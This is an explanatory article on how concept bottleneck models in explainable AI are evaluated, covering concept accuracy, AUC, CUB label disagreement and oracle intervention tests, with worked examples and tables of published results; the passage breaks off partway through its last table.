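# How concept bottleneck models are evaluated: concept accuracy, interventions and concept localisation

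## What a concept bottleneck model claims to explain

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is a machine-learning model that first predicts a list of named concepts, such as "curved beak" or "bone spur". It then predicts its final label, such as a bird species or a grade of arthritis, from those concepts alone. The design belongs to explainable artificial intelligence, the field that tries to make the outputs of neural networks intelligible to their users. Unlike an ordinary image classifier, whose layers contain only unnamed numbers, a CBM has a narrow layer in which each number represents a named concept. A user can read that layer as the reason for the label.

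*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) gave the design its name and present form. Systems from 2009 had already used named attributes to recognise faces and animals, but neural networks that predicted labels directly from the input soon became more accurate. The 2020 paper showed that an existing network needs only two changes to become a concept bottleneck model. One layer is resized to have one unit per concept, and training adds a penalty when a unit's value differs from the annotated value of its concept. The idea spread quickly. Of the works that Knab, Steinmann and colleagues surveyed in *What's in the Bottle?* (2026), two date from 2020 and 50 from 2025, and more than 80 per cent deal only with images.

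### Two stages and one formula

Let x be the input, say a photograph. The concept predictor g turns x into a set of concept scores, one for each concept, usually between 0 (absent) and 1 (present). The label predictor h turns those scores into the label:

label = h(g(x))

The photograph appears in this formula only inside g, so the label predictor receives only the concept scores. As Knab and colleagues point out, this design assumes that the concepts contain all the information about the label that is in the input. If the list of concepts is incomplete, either the model loses accuracy or its scores carry information about the label that the concept names do not express. Researchers call the second problem leakage.

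The concept predictor is typically a deep network. The label predictor is usually simple, often a single linear layer, so that a person can follow it. In a linear layer, each concept has a weight for each class, and the total for a class is the sum of each concept's score times its weight, plus a constant called the bias. Aysel, Cai and Prugel-Bennett (2025), in *Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, call the product of weight and score the local importance of a concept for one image. They warn against judging importance by the score alone, because the weight may greatly increase or reduce the score's effect.

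The made-up example below shows the arithmetic. The model uses four concepts to distinguish two species, A and B. It predicts species A if the total is positive and species B if it is negative. The bias is −2.0.

| Concept | Score | True value | Weight towards A | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red wing | 0.9 | 1 | 2.0 | 1.80 |
| Curved beak | 0.8 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.20 |
| Yellow leg | 0.2 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.10 |
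| Black crown | 0.6 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.12 |

The four products add up to 3.02, and the bias brings the total down to 1.02. The model therefore outputs species A, but the bird is species B. A user reading the explanation can see that the red wing and the curved beak account for nearly all of the positive evidence, and that the black crown contributes little despite its score of 0.6. The user can also look at the bird and see that its beak is not curved.

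### Independent, sequential and joint training

Each training example consists of an input x, its true concept values c and its true label y. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training the two predictors on this data, and the choice affects how the label predictor uses the concept scores.

Independent training fits g to predict c from x and separately fits h to predict y from the true values of c. The two are combined only at test time, when h receives g(x), with errors and intermediate values that were absent from its training data.

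Sequential training fits g in the same way, then fits h on the scores that g produces. The label predictor can adapt to the concept predictor's typical mistakes and to any other information in the scores.

Joint training fits both at once by minimising a weighted sum:

label loss + λ × concept loss

A loss is a number that grows as predictions get worse, and λ sets how heavily concept errors count. The model becomes an ordinary classifier as λ approaches 0, because the concept loss drops out, and the result approaches sequential training as λ grows without limit. For values in between, the label loss can move concept scores away from their annotated values where that helps predict the label. Koh and colleagues chose the λ with the best task accuracy among settings that kept concept accuracy high on held-out data. They used 0.01 for birds and 1 for knee X-rays.

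In classification, g outputs a logit for each concept, an unbounded number that a squashing function converts into a probability. The sequential and joint bird models of Koh and colleagues feed the label predictor these logits rather than probabilities. A person overwriting a score by hand therefore can't enter 0 for "absent" or 1 for "present", because those numbers don't have those meanings on the logit scale.

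### Concept embedding models, post-hoc CBMs and label-free CBMs

The original design requires a concept label for every training image, and it can lose accuracy when the concepts are not enough to determine the task label. Most later variants are designed to remove one or both of these limitations.

A concept embedding model represents each concept by a vector, a list of numbers, instead of the single score used in the original concept bottleneck model. Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues proposed it in *Concept Embedding Models* (2022) to handle incomplete concept sets. For each concept, the network computes two vectors from the image, v⁺ for when the concept is present and v⁻ for when it is absent, and uses them to compute a probability p that the concept is present. It then mixes the two vectors as p·v⁺ + (1 − p)·v⁻ and passes the mixtures for all concepts to the label predictor.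 If the model sets p to 0.1 but an expert knows that the concept is present, the expert can set p to 1, which makes the mixture equal to v⁺. Training includes random corrections of this kind so that the label predictor responds to experts' corrections after training.

The user of a concept embedding model reads the probability p, but the label predictor uses the vectors. Because the network computes v⁺ and v⁻ anew for each image, the vectors can contain more information than p does. *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (2026) formally defines the middle layer of a CBM as a list of numbers between 0 and 1, and that of a concept embedding model as a list of vectors, with a further function that computes a concept value from each vector.

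A post-hoc CBM starts from a network that someone has already trained, and leaves it unchanged. Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, took 50 pairs of images for each concept, with and without it, and fitted a linear boundary between the two groups in the network's feature space. The direction perpendicular to the boundary stands for the concept, and the concept score of a new image is the projection of its features onto that direction:

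score = (features · direction) / ‖direction‖²

A sparse linear predictor, in which most weights are zero, then predicts the label from the concepts. When no images have been annotated for a concept, CLIP, a network that places images and texts in a shared space, can supply the concept's direction from a text description. Yuksekgonul and colleagues also built a hybrid version, which adds a second predictor that goes directly from the features to the label. The hybrid recovers most of the accuracy lost to the bottleneck by using information that doesn't pass through the concepts.

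Label-free CBMs are trained without concept labels. In *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) asked the language model GPT-3 to list the most important features for recognising each class, then removed names that were too long, too close to a class name or near-duplicates of each other. They computed CLIP's similarity between every training image and every remaining name, and trained one unit per concept so that its activation across the images follows those similarities. They then removed units that matched their concept poorly on validation data. This left 211 concepts for the bird dataset, and nobody checked them against individual photographs during training. The meaning of a concept's score therefore depends on what CLIP associates with the concept's name.

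### The bird and knee datasets

The standard benchmark for CBMs is Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 (CUB), a set of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. The task is to name the species. For each photograph, a single crowdworker who was not a bird expert gave yes-or-no annotations for 312 attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) describes two further kinds of annotation. Each attribute has a certainty score from 1 (not observable) to 4 (definitely). The dataset also gives the positions of 15 body parts, called keypoints, and marks whether each part is visible, so researchers can check whether a model has used the right part of the bird.

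Most work on CBMs uses a processed version of these annotations. Because the crowdworkers' answers contain errors, Koh and colleagues took a majority vote within each species. For example, if more than half of the crows in the data have black wings, every crow gets the label "black wing". They then kept only the attributes that were present in at least 10 species after the vote, which reduced the number of attributes from 312 to 112. The resulting labels are class-level, meaning they are identical for every image of a species. The original annotations are instance-level labels, which record what one person marked for one photograph. The two disagree when a bird differs from the majority of its species, as males and females or young and adult birds often do. They also disagree when a typical attribute is out of sight, such as when a class-level label marks a yellow leg as present in a photograph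 where the legs are under water.

The other dataset in the founding paper comes from the Osteoarthritis Initiative (OAI). It has 36,369 data points from knee X-rays, and the task is to predict the Kellgren-Lawrence grade, which measures the severity of osteoarthritis. Koh and colleagues merged the two lowest grades and treated the remaining four levels as a numerical scale. Their concepts are 10 graded findings of bone spurs, hardening of the bone and narrowing of the joint space, each at a particular place in the knee. They discarded eight rarer findings that were absent from at least 95 per cent of the training X-rays. Unlike CUB, OAI has instance-level concept labels, so two knees with the same grade can have different concept values. Radiologists also use these findings to assign the grade, whereas the 112 crowdsourced attributes in CUB don't define a bird's species.

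### Correct value, dependence and right evidence

Suppose the invented model outputs "species A" along with "curved beak: 0.8". A user will infer that the bird has a curved beak, that the curved beak counted towards the label, and that the model based the 0.8 score on the beak itself. Each of these claims can be true or false independently of the others.

Whether the concept value is correct is a question about the bird. In the invented case the value is wrong.

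Whether the predicted label depends on a concept's value is a question about the model, which Koh and colleagues separate from questions about causes in the world. Swelling may predict arthritis well without causing it, and correcting a wrong swelling score can still improve the predicted grade. If the label predictor uses anything besides the meanings of the named concepts, the concept scores are at best a partial explanation of the label.

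Whether the score rests on the right evidence is a question about the path from pixels to concept. The invented score of 0.9 for "red wing" is close to the true value and weighs heavily in the total, yet the concept predictor could have derived it from the shape of the head, if the red-winged birds in its training data shared a head shape. Saralajew and colleagues describe such a score as predictive but not visually grounded. A grounded score is one driven by the evidence that a person would use to recognise the concept. (The word has a wider sense in the survey by Knab and colleagues, where it covers any way of linking a concept to patterns in the data.)

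Ungrounded scores also undermine corrections. Saralajew and colleagues argue that if the "curved beak" score tracks the look of the whole species, the label predictor has learned to treat it as evidence of species. When a person examines the beak and corrects the score, the predictor will use the new value as if it described the look of the whole species.

Researchers have developed different tests for the three claims:

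- To find out whether concept values are correct, they compare the values with annotations and report concept accuracy.
- To find out whether the label depends on a concept, they intervene: they replace its score and recompute the label. Leakage measures deal with exclusivity, by estimating how much the scores or vectors reveal about the label beyond what the concepts express.
- To find out whether the evidence is right, they draw heatmaps of the image regions behind a score, measure how close the hottest point lies to the annotated body part, or cover that part and see whether the score falls.

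A good result on one of these tests does not imply a good result on the others, although researchers have sometimes assumed that it does. Koh and colleagues took high concept accuracy as a sign that a model's concepts match the true ones and that interventions would therefore work. In a footnote, they added the usual caveat that a model can score well on a skewed validation set even if it has learned spurious correlations. Much of the later work on evaluation examines this problem.

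*xAI-CV* (Nguyen, Pham and Vo, 2025), a survey of explainable computer vision, describes the metrics for CBMs as moving from accuracy figures in 2020, to intervention checks and heatmap comparisons from 2021, to the three quantitative scores that Aysel and colleagues proposed in 2025.

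## Comparing predictions with labels: task accuracy and concept accuracy

The most direct test of a concept bottleneck model is to compare its outputs on inputs held back from training with the annotations. Koh and colleagues defined two such measures. Task accuracy is how well the whole model, h(g(x)), predicts the label. Concept accuracy is how well the concept predictor, g(x), predicts the annotated concepts, averaged over all concepts. Many papers report the complements, task error and concept error.

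For yes-or-no concepts, the evaluator turns each score into a decision, usually by counting a concept as present if its score is above 0.5. In the invented bird example, the scores 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.6 become present, present, absent and present. The true values are present, absent, absent and present, so three of the four decisions are right and concept accuracy is 75 per cent. The predicted species is wrong, so the photograph counts as an error in task accuracy. Over a test set, concept accuracy is the share of image-concept pairs for which the decision matches the annotation. With 112 concepts per photograph, a concept accuracy of 97 per cent still leaves an average of three or four wrong concepts per photograph.

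Graded concepts, such as the severity of a bone spur, need a measure of distance. The usual one is the root mean square error (RMSE):

RMSE = √(mean of (predicted value − true value)²)

If three knees have true grades 0, 1 and 3, and a model predicts 0.5, 1 and 2, the errors are 0.5, 0 and 1. Their squares average 0.42, so the RMSE is 0.65. Because the errors are squared, one large error raises the RMSE more than several small errors with the same total. Koh and colleagues rescaled the knee concepts so that each had a standard deviation of 1 in the training data. A concept RMSE of 0.5 is therefore half a standard deviation, and a model that always predicted the average value would have an RMSE of about 1.

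### Rare concepts and AUC

Most concepts are absent from most photographs, so plain accuracy overstates how well a model predicts them. Koh and colleagues report an average of about one present label to nine absent ones in the bird dataset CUB. At that ratio, a predictor that always answers "absent" is right 90 per cent of the time. Koh and colleagues gave present labels extra weight during training to discourage such predictions, but concept accuracy on the test set does not include this weighting.

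The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) avoids the problem. The curve plots the share of present concepts that a model detects against the share of absent ones that it wrongly flags, as the threshold falls. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen image with the concept scores higher than a randomly chosen image without it. A constant predictor gets 50 per cent and perfect separation gets 100 per cent. For example, if two images with a concept score 0.4 and 0.2, and three without it score 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, the model ranks five of the six pairs correctly and its AUC is 83 per cent. It would still miss the concept in both images at a threshold of 0.5. PyC Team's *Quantitative metrics in concept interpretability*, a chapter that accompanies a software library for concept-based models, suggests averaging AUC across concepts when they are highly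 imbalanced, because a classifier that always gives the majority answer can otherwise do well without learning anything.

The 2026 audit of CUB by Saralajew and colleagues shows how far the two measures can diverge. They trained three models on instance-level labels:

| Model | Concept accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Jointly trained CBM | 80.2% | 64.0% |
| Concept embedding model | 79.8% | 66.6% |
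| CBM restricted to small image patches | 74.8% | 70.2% |

The model with a concept accuracy of 79.8 per cent has an AUC of 66.6 per cent, which means that, given one photograph with a concept and one without it, the model gives the higher score to the wrong photograph about a third of the time. The two measures also rank the models in opposite orders. The first two models differ in accuracy by no more than the variation between training runs, but the restricted model is five points behind on accuracy and clearly ahead on AUC.

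AUC also misses some errors, because it depends only on the order of the scores. A model that gave 0.4 to every image with a curved beak and 0.3 to every image without one would have a perfect AUC, but with a threshold of 0.5 it would predict "no curved beak" every time. Accuracy counts these errors, so the two figures should be reported together.

### The 2020 results on birds and knees

Koh and colleagues compared their three training methods with a standard network that had the same layers but no concept training. To get concept predictions from the standard network, they used probes, simple predictors fitted to its frozen internal features. Lower is better throughout:

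| Model | Knee grade, RMSE | Bird species, error | Knee concepts, RMSE | Bird concepts, error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% | 0.529 | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% | 0.527 | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% | 0.543 | 3.1% |
| Standard network | 0.441 | 17.5% | 0.680 (probe) | 9.3% (probe) |

Koh and colleagues concluded from these results that there was no trade-off between high task accuracy and high concept accuracy. The knee results support this, since the sequential and joint models graded knees better than the standard network. The sequential model also needed only about a quarter of the training data to match the standard network. The bird results support the conclusion less well. The standard network named the species correctly in 82.5 per cent of photographs and the joint model in 80.1 per cent, while the other two CBMs were more than six points behind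 the standard network. In the caption to their plot of task error and concept error, Koh and colleagues acknowledged "some trade-off" on CUB, where joint models that put more weight on the species had lower task error.

PyC Team measure concept completeness as the ratio of a CBM's task performance to a black-box model's. With the standard network as the black box, the joint bird model has a ratio of 97 per cent. The ratio measures how much accuracy the bottleneck loses. It can't establish that the remaining accuracy comes from the meanings of the concepts, since any other information in the concept scores raises it too.

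The bird concepts also show the effect of imbalance. The CBMs predicted them with about 97 per cent accuracy, compared with about 91 per cent for the probes. Koh and colleagues also reported the F1 score, which combines the share of "present" predictions that are right with the share of present concepts that the model finds, and does not count correct "absent" predictions. The CBMs had an F1 score of 0.92, compared with 0.77 for the probes.

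High concept accuracy doesn't guarantee high task accuracy on unfamiliar images. In a further experiment, Koh and colleagues cut the birds out of their photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds. They paired each species with one type of background in training and changed the pairings for the test. The joint model predicted 93.1 per cent of the concepts correctly but identified the species in only 51.8 per cent of the images, compared with 37.3 per cent for the standard network.

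### When the average hides failed concepts

An average over 112 concepts can stay high while the ones that matter fail. Park, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, produced an extreme case by flipping a random share of the concept labels before training on CUB:

| Labels flipped | Concept accuracy | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.5% | 74.3% |
| 20% | 91.6% | 50.4% |
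| 40% | 85.4% | 4.0% |

The concept accuracy of 85.4 per cent alone would give a reader little reason to suspect that the model was almost useless at naming birds. The errors were concentrated in about 23 per cent of the concepts, those whose accuracy fell by more than the average. At the highest noise level, the model got these right only 39.6 per cent of the time, worse than tossing a coin, while accuracy on the remaining concepts was 98.6 per cent. For 189 of the 200 species, the five concepts with the most influence on the label were all among the 23 per cent.

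Park and colleagues suggest that rarity is partly responsible. Many CUB concepts are labelled present in few images, and random flipping adds so many false "present" labels that the true ones are hard to learn from. The same pattern appeared on Animals with Attributes 2 (AwA2), a dataset of animal photographs, where flipping 40 per cent of the labels lowered concept accuracy by only about three points but task accuracy from 86.5 to 41.9 per cent. Human errors tend to cluster on particular attributes, unlike random flips, so these figures don't predict the effect of real annotation mistakes. They are still a reason to publish accuracy for each concept separately. Koh and colleagues did this in 2020, with histograms showing that every concept was predicted well.

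### How far the CUB labels agree with each other

All these figures depend on the labels. Class-level labels give every image of a species the same concept values, so a model that recognises the species can reach 100 per cent concept accuracy without examining a beak or a wing. Saralajew and colleagues compared these labels with what the crowdworker recorded for each photograph and found that they agreed on about 82 per cent of image-concept pairs. Keeping only the answers that crowdworkers had marked as definite discarded almost half of the pairs but raised agreement to just 84 per cent, so annotators' uncertainty explains little of the mismatch.

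Saralajew and colleagues identify three sources of disagreement:

- **Visibility.** Typical attributes are often out of sight, especially those of the wings and tail.
- **Majority voting.** The vote overrules birds that differ from most of their species.
- **Annotator error.** Some crowdworkers marked body and tail attributes in photographs that show only the head. Koh and colleagues also noticed that some workers called a belly red where others called it rufous, a reddish brown.

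In 64 to 65 per cent of the disagreements, the crowdworker marked a concept as present but the class-level label was "absent". Hidden parts have the opposite effect, with the crowdworker marking "absent" and the label being "present", so they can explain at most the remaining third or so, about 6 per cent of all pairs. Most of the disagreements must come from minority plumages outvoted by the rest of the species and from crowdworkers who marked attributes wrongly or under another name.

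Saralajew and colleagues tested how well the recorded concepts predict the species without the images. They trained a linear model, a small neural network and an ensemble of decision trees to identify the species from the true instance-level values of the 112 concepts. The neural network did best, with 37.5 per cent accuracy, compared with 0.5 per cent for random guessing. Reported accuracies for concept bottleneck models on CUB are commonly above 70 per cent, even though these models have to predict the concepts first.

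This gap doesn't prove that those models bypass their concepts. Saralajew and colleagues treat 37.5 per cent as the centre of a reference band instead of a ceiling, because the annotations are noisy and a model can detect degrees of evidence that a yes-or-no answer leaves out. The class-level labels support this caution. They give each species its own combination of the 112 values, which is in principle enough to tell all 200 species apart. Much of this information is lost when one untrained person records what is visible in one photograph. A model with 75 per cent task accuracy may be identifying the attributes better than the crowdworkers did, or it may be using something other than the named attributes. Task accuracy can't distinguish these cases.

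### Does concept accuracy above 82 per cent come from species cues?

Saralajew and colleagues argue from the agreement figure that a concept predictor following the evidence in each photograph would match the class-level labels on only about 82 per cent of pairs. They conclude that a model can score well above that only by predicting attributes typical of the species but not visible in the image. If they are right, the 97 per cent reported in 2020 suggests that the concept predictor recognises species.

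The argument treats the crowdworker's answers as the truth about each photograph, but some of the disagreement is the crowdworker's own error, which a good reader of the image would not reproduce. Let e be the share of crowdworker answers that are wrong about the photograph, and d the share of pairs in which the photograph really does depart from the class-level label. For yes-or-no concepts, the crowdworker and the class-level label disagree when exactly one of these things happens. If the two are independent, then

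0.18 = d(1 − e) + e(1 − d), so d = (0.18 − e) / (1 − 2e)

A perfect reader of the photographs would agree with the class-level labels on a share 1 − d of the pairs:

| Crowdworker error (e) | Agreement of a perfect reader with class-level labels |
|---|---|
| 0% | 82% |
| 5% | 86% |
| 10% | 90% |
| 15% | 96% |

So 82 per cent is the lowest value in a range, and it applies only if the crowdworkers made no mistakes. Nobody has measured e for these 112 concepts. Several bird experts could measure it by relabelling a sample of the photographs.

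The audit's appendix reports a result above the supposed ceiling. Saralajew and colleagues scored the CBM and the concept embedding model trained on instance-level labels against class-level labels, which neither model had seen in training. Both matched 84.1 per cent of the class-level labels, two percentage points more than the crowdworkers did. Averaging over thousands of noisy answers may have cancelled some individual mistakes, and the models may also have picked up species cues from the instance-level labels. The result therefore weakens the case for the ceiling but doesn't show how the models exceeded it.

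Imbalance is a further problem for the argument. If a concept is absent nine times out of ten, a model that always predicts "absent" is 90 per cent accurate without using any cue. An accuracy of 82 per cent therefore can't serve as a general threshold for suspicion, although imbalance doesn't explain the results of the best models, whose AUC is about 90 per cent with class-level labels.

The inference is more convincing when concept accuracy is very high. A model could reach 95 per cent by reading the attributes from the photographs only if the crowdworkers were wrong in about one answer in seven and nearly all the birds visibly showed their species' typical attributes. This is possible, but hidden parts make it less likely, because a model can get the colour of a hidden leg right only by inferring it from the rest of the picture. Near-perfect concept accuracy on CUB is therefore good circumstantial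 evidence that a model relies on species cues. Direct evidence requires testing which parts of the image produce the concept scores, which Saralajew and colleagues also did.

Scoring models against instance-level labels doesn't remove the difficulty. Class-level and instance-level labels agree 82 per cent of the time, so a model that recognised every species and looked up its class-level values would score 82 per cent. The models trained on the instance-level labels scored lower, at about 80 per cent.

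### Datasets used in 123 papers

These problems with CUB matter because much research relies on it. Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, counted the datasets used in 123 papers on concept bottleneck models published since 2020 and noted the defects in the concepts of the ten most common. CUB appears in 72 of the papers, more than three times as many as any other dataset.

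| Dataset | Task | Papers | Defects in the concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | Bird species | 72 | Noisy, missing, subjective, no clear use |
| AwA2 | Animal species | 22 | Noisy, missing, no clear use |
| CelebA | Facial attributes | 21 | Noisy, subjective, no clear use |
| SkinCon | Skin lesion type | 15 | Noisy, subjective |
| Derm7pt | Melanoma | 10 | Subjective |
| CheXpert | Chest abnormalities | 7 | Noisy, missing, subjective |
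| OAI | Osteoarthritis severity | 6 | Missing (noise not checkable) |
| PH2 | Melanoma | 4 | Subjective |
| CEBaB | Restaurant ratings | 4 | Noisy, missing, subjective, no clear use |
| DTD | Material texture | 4 | Subjective, no clear use |

"Missing" means that some concept values were not recorded, and "no clear use" means that correcting a concept has no obvious practical purpose. Every dataset has at least one defect. Skirzyński and colleagues point out that a poor result on such data may be due to the labels as much as the model, and they built artificial datasets with known concepts to separate the two causes.

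Some concept labels in the knee data are assumed values. Except for joint space narrowing, radiologists recorded findings only for participants who had at least grade 2 arthritis in one knee at some point in the study. Koh and colleagues followed earlier researchers in setting the missing findings to zero for everyone else. The concepts therefore could not distinguish most grade 0 knees from grade 1 knees, so they merged the two grades. A prediction of "no bone spur" for one of these participants counts as correct even though no radiologist checked the label.

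Low concept accuracy against sound labels is enough to discredit an explanation, because the user would be reading false statements about the input. High concept accuracy makes the statements more credible, but it does not show how they affect the prediction. PyC Team illustrate this with a driving model that correctly decides whether to cross a junction, although changing the value of its "ambulance" concept does not affect the decision. Comparing outputs with labels would not reveal this problem, so the evaluator has to change the concept by hand and recompute the decision.

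## Correcting concepts by hand: intervention tests

In an intervention test, the evaluator usually replaces the model's concept scores with the true values. If the label predictor uses the concept scores, correcting them should make its labels more accurate.

Koh and colleagues imagined a radiologist who notices that the model has mistaken an artefact in an X-ray for a bone spur and corrects the error. In their experiments, and in most later ones, a program makes the correction instead, by looking up the annotated value and entering it. Researchers call such a program an oracle.

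### Procedure, accuracy gain and area under the curve

The test has four steps:

1. Choose a set S of concepts to correct for each input.
2. Replace the scores of the concepts in S with their annotated values and leave the other scores alone.
3. Run the label predictor h on the mixture.
4. Repeat with larger sets, and plot task accuracy against the number of corrected concepts.

Skirzyński and colleagues call the largest permitted size of S the budget, and they keep the protocol the same for every model they compare.

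The accuracy gain is the task accuracy after n corrections minus the task accuracy before any. If a model classifies 76 per cent of birds correctly and five corrections per photograph raise this to 85 per cent, the gain is nine percentage points.

The area under the intervention curve summarises the curve in one number, which PyC Team compute as the average task performance over a chosen list of correction sets. In their worked example, a small traffic-light model scores 0.947 with no corrections, 0.947 or 0.945 after correcting one concept, depending on which, and 0.943 after correcting both. PyC Team take the average of 0.9455 as a sign that interventions improve the model, but no correction raised the score. The area is large only because the model was already accurate, so readers need the starting accuracy and the gain to interpret it. A small gain is also ambiguous, because a model that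 already predicts its concepts almost perfectly leaves little to correct.

### When a true value makes the label worse

The invented bird model from the first section outputs species A for a bird of species B. The table corrects its four concepts one after another:

| Corrected concepts | Total | Label |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.02 | A (wrong) |
| Curved beak | −0.18 | B (right) |
| Curved beak, red wing | 0.02 | A (wrong) |
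| Curved beak, red wing, yellow leg | 0.12 | A (wrong) |
| All four | 0.20 | A (wrong) |

Changing "curved beak" from 0.8 to 0 lowers the total by 1.20 and corrects the label. Changing "red wing" from 0.9 to 1 then adds 0.20 and makes the label wrong again, even though 1 is the true value. The weights and bias suit soft scores such as 0.9. If the red-winged birds in the training data typically scored 0.9, the label predictor learned to separate the species at that level, and a score of 1 is higher than its usual input.

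Accuracy may fall as concepts are corrected because the inputs change from soft scores to exact zeros and ones, so a falling curve doesn't prove that the label predictor ignores the concepts. One control is to feed the label predictor the model's own concept scores rounded to 0 or 1, which changes the format without adding information about the true concept values.

### Setting logits and correcting groups

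The mismatch is greater in the 2020 paper's sequential and joint bird models, whose label predictors take logits as input. Koh and colleagues set an absent concept's logit to the 5th percentile of that concept's logits over the training data, and a present concept's logit to the 95th percentile.

The percentile rule works less well for rare concepts. A concept that belongs to only 10 of the 200 species is present in about 5 per cent of the photographs. Even if the model ranks every photograph correctly, the 95th percentile lies at the border between photographs with the concept and those without it, so the "present" value barely indicates that the concept is present. Koh and colleagues suspected that their rule was making corrections less effective. They trained another joint model whose label predictor received probabilities instead of logits. It responded better to corrections, but its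 error before any correction was 22.4 per cent, compared with 19.9 per cent for the ordinary joint model.

Many bird concepts are alternative answers to one question, such as "red wing", "black wing" and "brown wing" for wing colour. A person who looks at the wing can answer all of them at once. If an evaluator corrected only "red wing", the label predictor might receive high scores for both red and black, a combination that was rare in training. Koh and colleagues therefore corrected the concepts in a group together and counted the group as one query. The 112 concepts form 28 groups.

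### The 2020 curves for independent, sequential and joint training

For the knee X-rays, Koh and colleagues corrected the concepts in a fixed order, starting with the one whose correction had most improved the grades on held-out data. Two corrections reduced the RMSE of the predicted grade from above 0.4 to about 0.3. The independent model was slightly worse than the other two before any correction and the best of the three after all ten concepts were corrected. Its label predictor had been trained on true concept values, unlike those of the other two models. For the birds, they corrected groups of concepts in random order. The independent model again responded best, and all the models needed several corrected groups before accuracy rose much.

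Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) reprinted these curves in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*. In the caption, they wrote that the joint and sequential models respond better than the independent one, but in the text they wrote the opposite, which agrees with the original paper. They also retrained the knee models, and the independent label predictor reached an RMSE of 0.16 when given all ten true concept values and 0.44 when given predicted ones.

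Two further knee experiments showed that accuracy doesn't predict how a model will respond to correction. Koh and colleagues trained a joint model with λ at 0.01 instead of 1, so concept errors hardly counted during training. Giving this model the true concepts slightly increased its error. They also replaced the three-layer label predictor with a single linear layer. Task and concept accuracy stayed much the same, but corrections helped less. Koh and colleagues could not explain why.

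The bird curves depend heavily on class-level labels. These labels give each species its own combination of values, so an oracle that enters all 112 values in effect gives the label predictor the species. Koh and colleagues acknowledge that their bird results are optimistic because they assume that experts make no mistakes and that all birds of a species look alike.

### Choosing which concepts to correct

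Experts have limited time, so the order in which they correct concepts matters. Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023) compared six ways of ranking concepts in *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*. In the table, s is the predicted score of a concept. D₁ and D₀ measure how much the class probabilities change if the concept is set to 1 or to 0. H is the entropy of the class probabilities, which measures how uncertain the model's prediction is, and H₁ and H₀ are the entropy after the concept is set to 1 or to 0.

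| Criterion | Corrects first the concept with | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|
| Random | no particular property | random number |
| Uncertainty | the least decided score | 1 ÷ distance of s from 0.5 |
| Concept error | the most wrong score | distance of s from the true value |
| Contribution | the most influence on the class outputs | sum over classes of the size of s × slope |
| Expected change | the largest expected shift in the label | s·D₁ + (1 − s)·D₀ |
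| Expected certainty | the largest expected fall in indecision | H − s·H₁ − (1 − s)·H₀ |

In the invented example, "black crown", with a score of 0.6, ranks first by uncertainty, but correcting it leaves the label wrong. So does correcting "red wing", which ranks first by contribution. Correcting "curved beak", which ranks first by concept error because its score is off by 0.8, fixes the label. But ranking by concept error requires knowing the true values in advance, so it is useful only as a benchmark for methods that a real user could apply.

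Shin and colleagues report that, with the same number of corrections, an informed order can reduce task error more than ten times compared with random order. Many of their individual comparisons show smaller gains. On CUB, halving the error took 43 corrections in random order and 12 when they were chosen by uncertainty. On SkinCon, a set of skin images, expected change worked best among the usable criteria, but its lead over random order was smaller.

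The advantage of informed selection over random order also depends on what counts as one correction, so results from papers that count corrections differently are not comparable. When Shin and colleagues corrected whole groups of concepts on CUB, halving the error took 11 of the 28 groups in random order and 7 when groups were chosen by uncertainty. The ratio between random and informed selection fell from about 3.6 to 1.6, and ranking by contribution no longer beat random order. Sharing one budget across a batch of images, so that difficult images received more corrections than easy ones, worked better than giving each image the same number.

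Expected change also takes more computation, needing 2k + 2 runs of the label predictor for k concepts, or 226 for the 112 concepts of CUB. The time this takes is normally trivial compared with a specialist's time. *Adaptive Test-Time Intervention for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) addresses settings such as emergency rooms, where a practitioner can correct only a few concepts per case, and ranks interactions between concepts for each example. In one restaurant review from CEBaB, its method was the only one tested that fixed the predicted rating, which it did with a single correction.

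Even correcting concepts in a perfect order can't eliminate the error when the concepts don't determine the label. Shin and colleagues found that correcting every concept brought the error to zero on CUB but left it at about 29 per cent on SkinCon. With the sequential and joint models on SkinCon, corrections increased the average error regardless of the criterion used to select them. They suggest that this may reflect leakage, and researchers have since designed leakage scores that predict how a model will respond to interventions.

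### Wrong values and mismatched edits

If setting concepts to their true values raises accuracy, an evaluator should also check that setting them to false values lowers it. Without this check, the evaluator can't rule out that the improvement comes from pushing the concept scores to extremes, regardless of what the concepts mean.

Shin and colleagues showed that the labels these models predict respond to concept values, even false ones, by examining a common practice. When a body part is out of sight, many researchers set its concepts to 0 during an intervention. The appendix of the 2020 paper describes this step, although its main text suggests that such concepts are left unchanged. Shin and colleagues selected CUB photographs for which the model had already predicted every concept correctly, so corrections should have changed nothing. When they set hidden concepts to 0, the error rose to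 more than seven times its original level. A black tern whose wings are out of sight still has black wings according to its class-level label, so entering "not black" moves the prediction towards other species.

Collins, Raman and colleagues (2023), in *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems*, tested corrections of varying quality. They mixed increasing amounts of noise into the concept values of chest X-rays and of images made from handwritten digits, until the values were random. Models trained on clean labels gained noticeably less from corrections even when the corrections contained little noise. Training on moderately noisy labels recovered some of the benefit, but too much noise in training was harmful.

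A more direct control applies each image's edits to the wrong concepts. Shi, Yan and colleagues (2026) used it in *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, on a model that turns both the image and the class names into concept scores and picks the class whose scores best match the image's. They added a fixed amount to the image's score for every concept that an object detector had marked as present. For the control, they shuffled the concepts, so each image got the same number of edits but the labels no longer matched the scores being changed.

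| Edit | ImageNet accuracy | CUB accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.7% | 76.5% |
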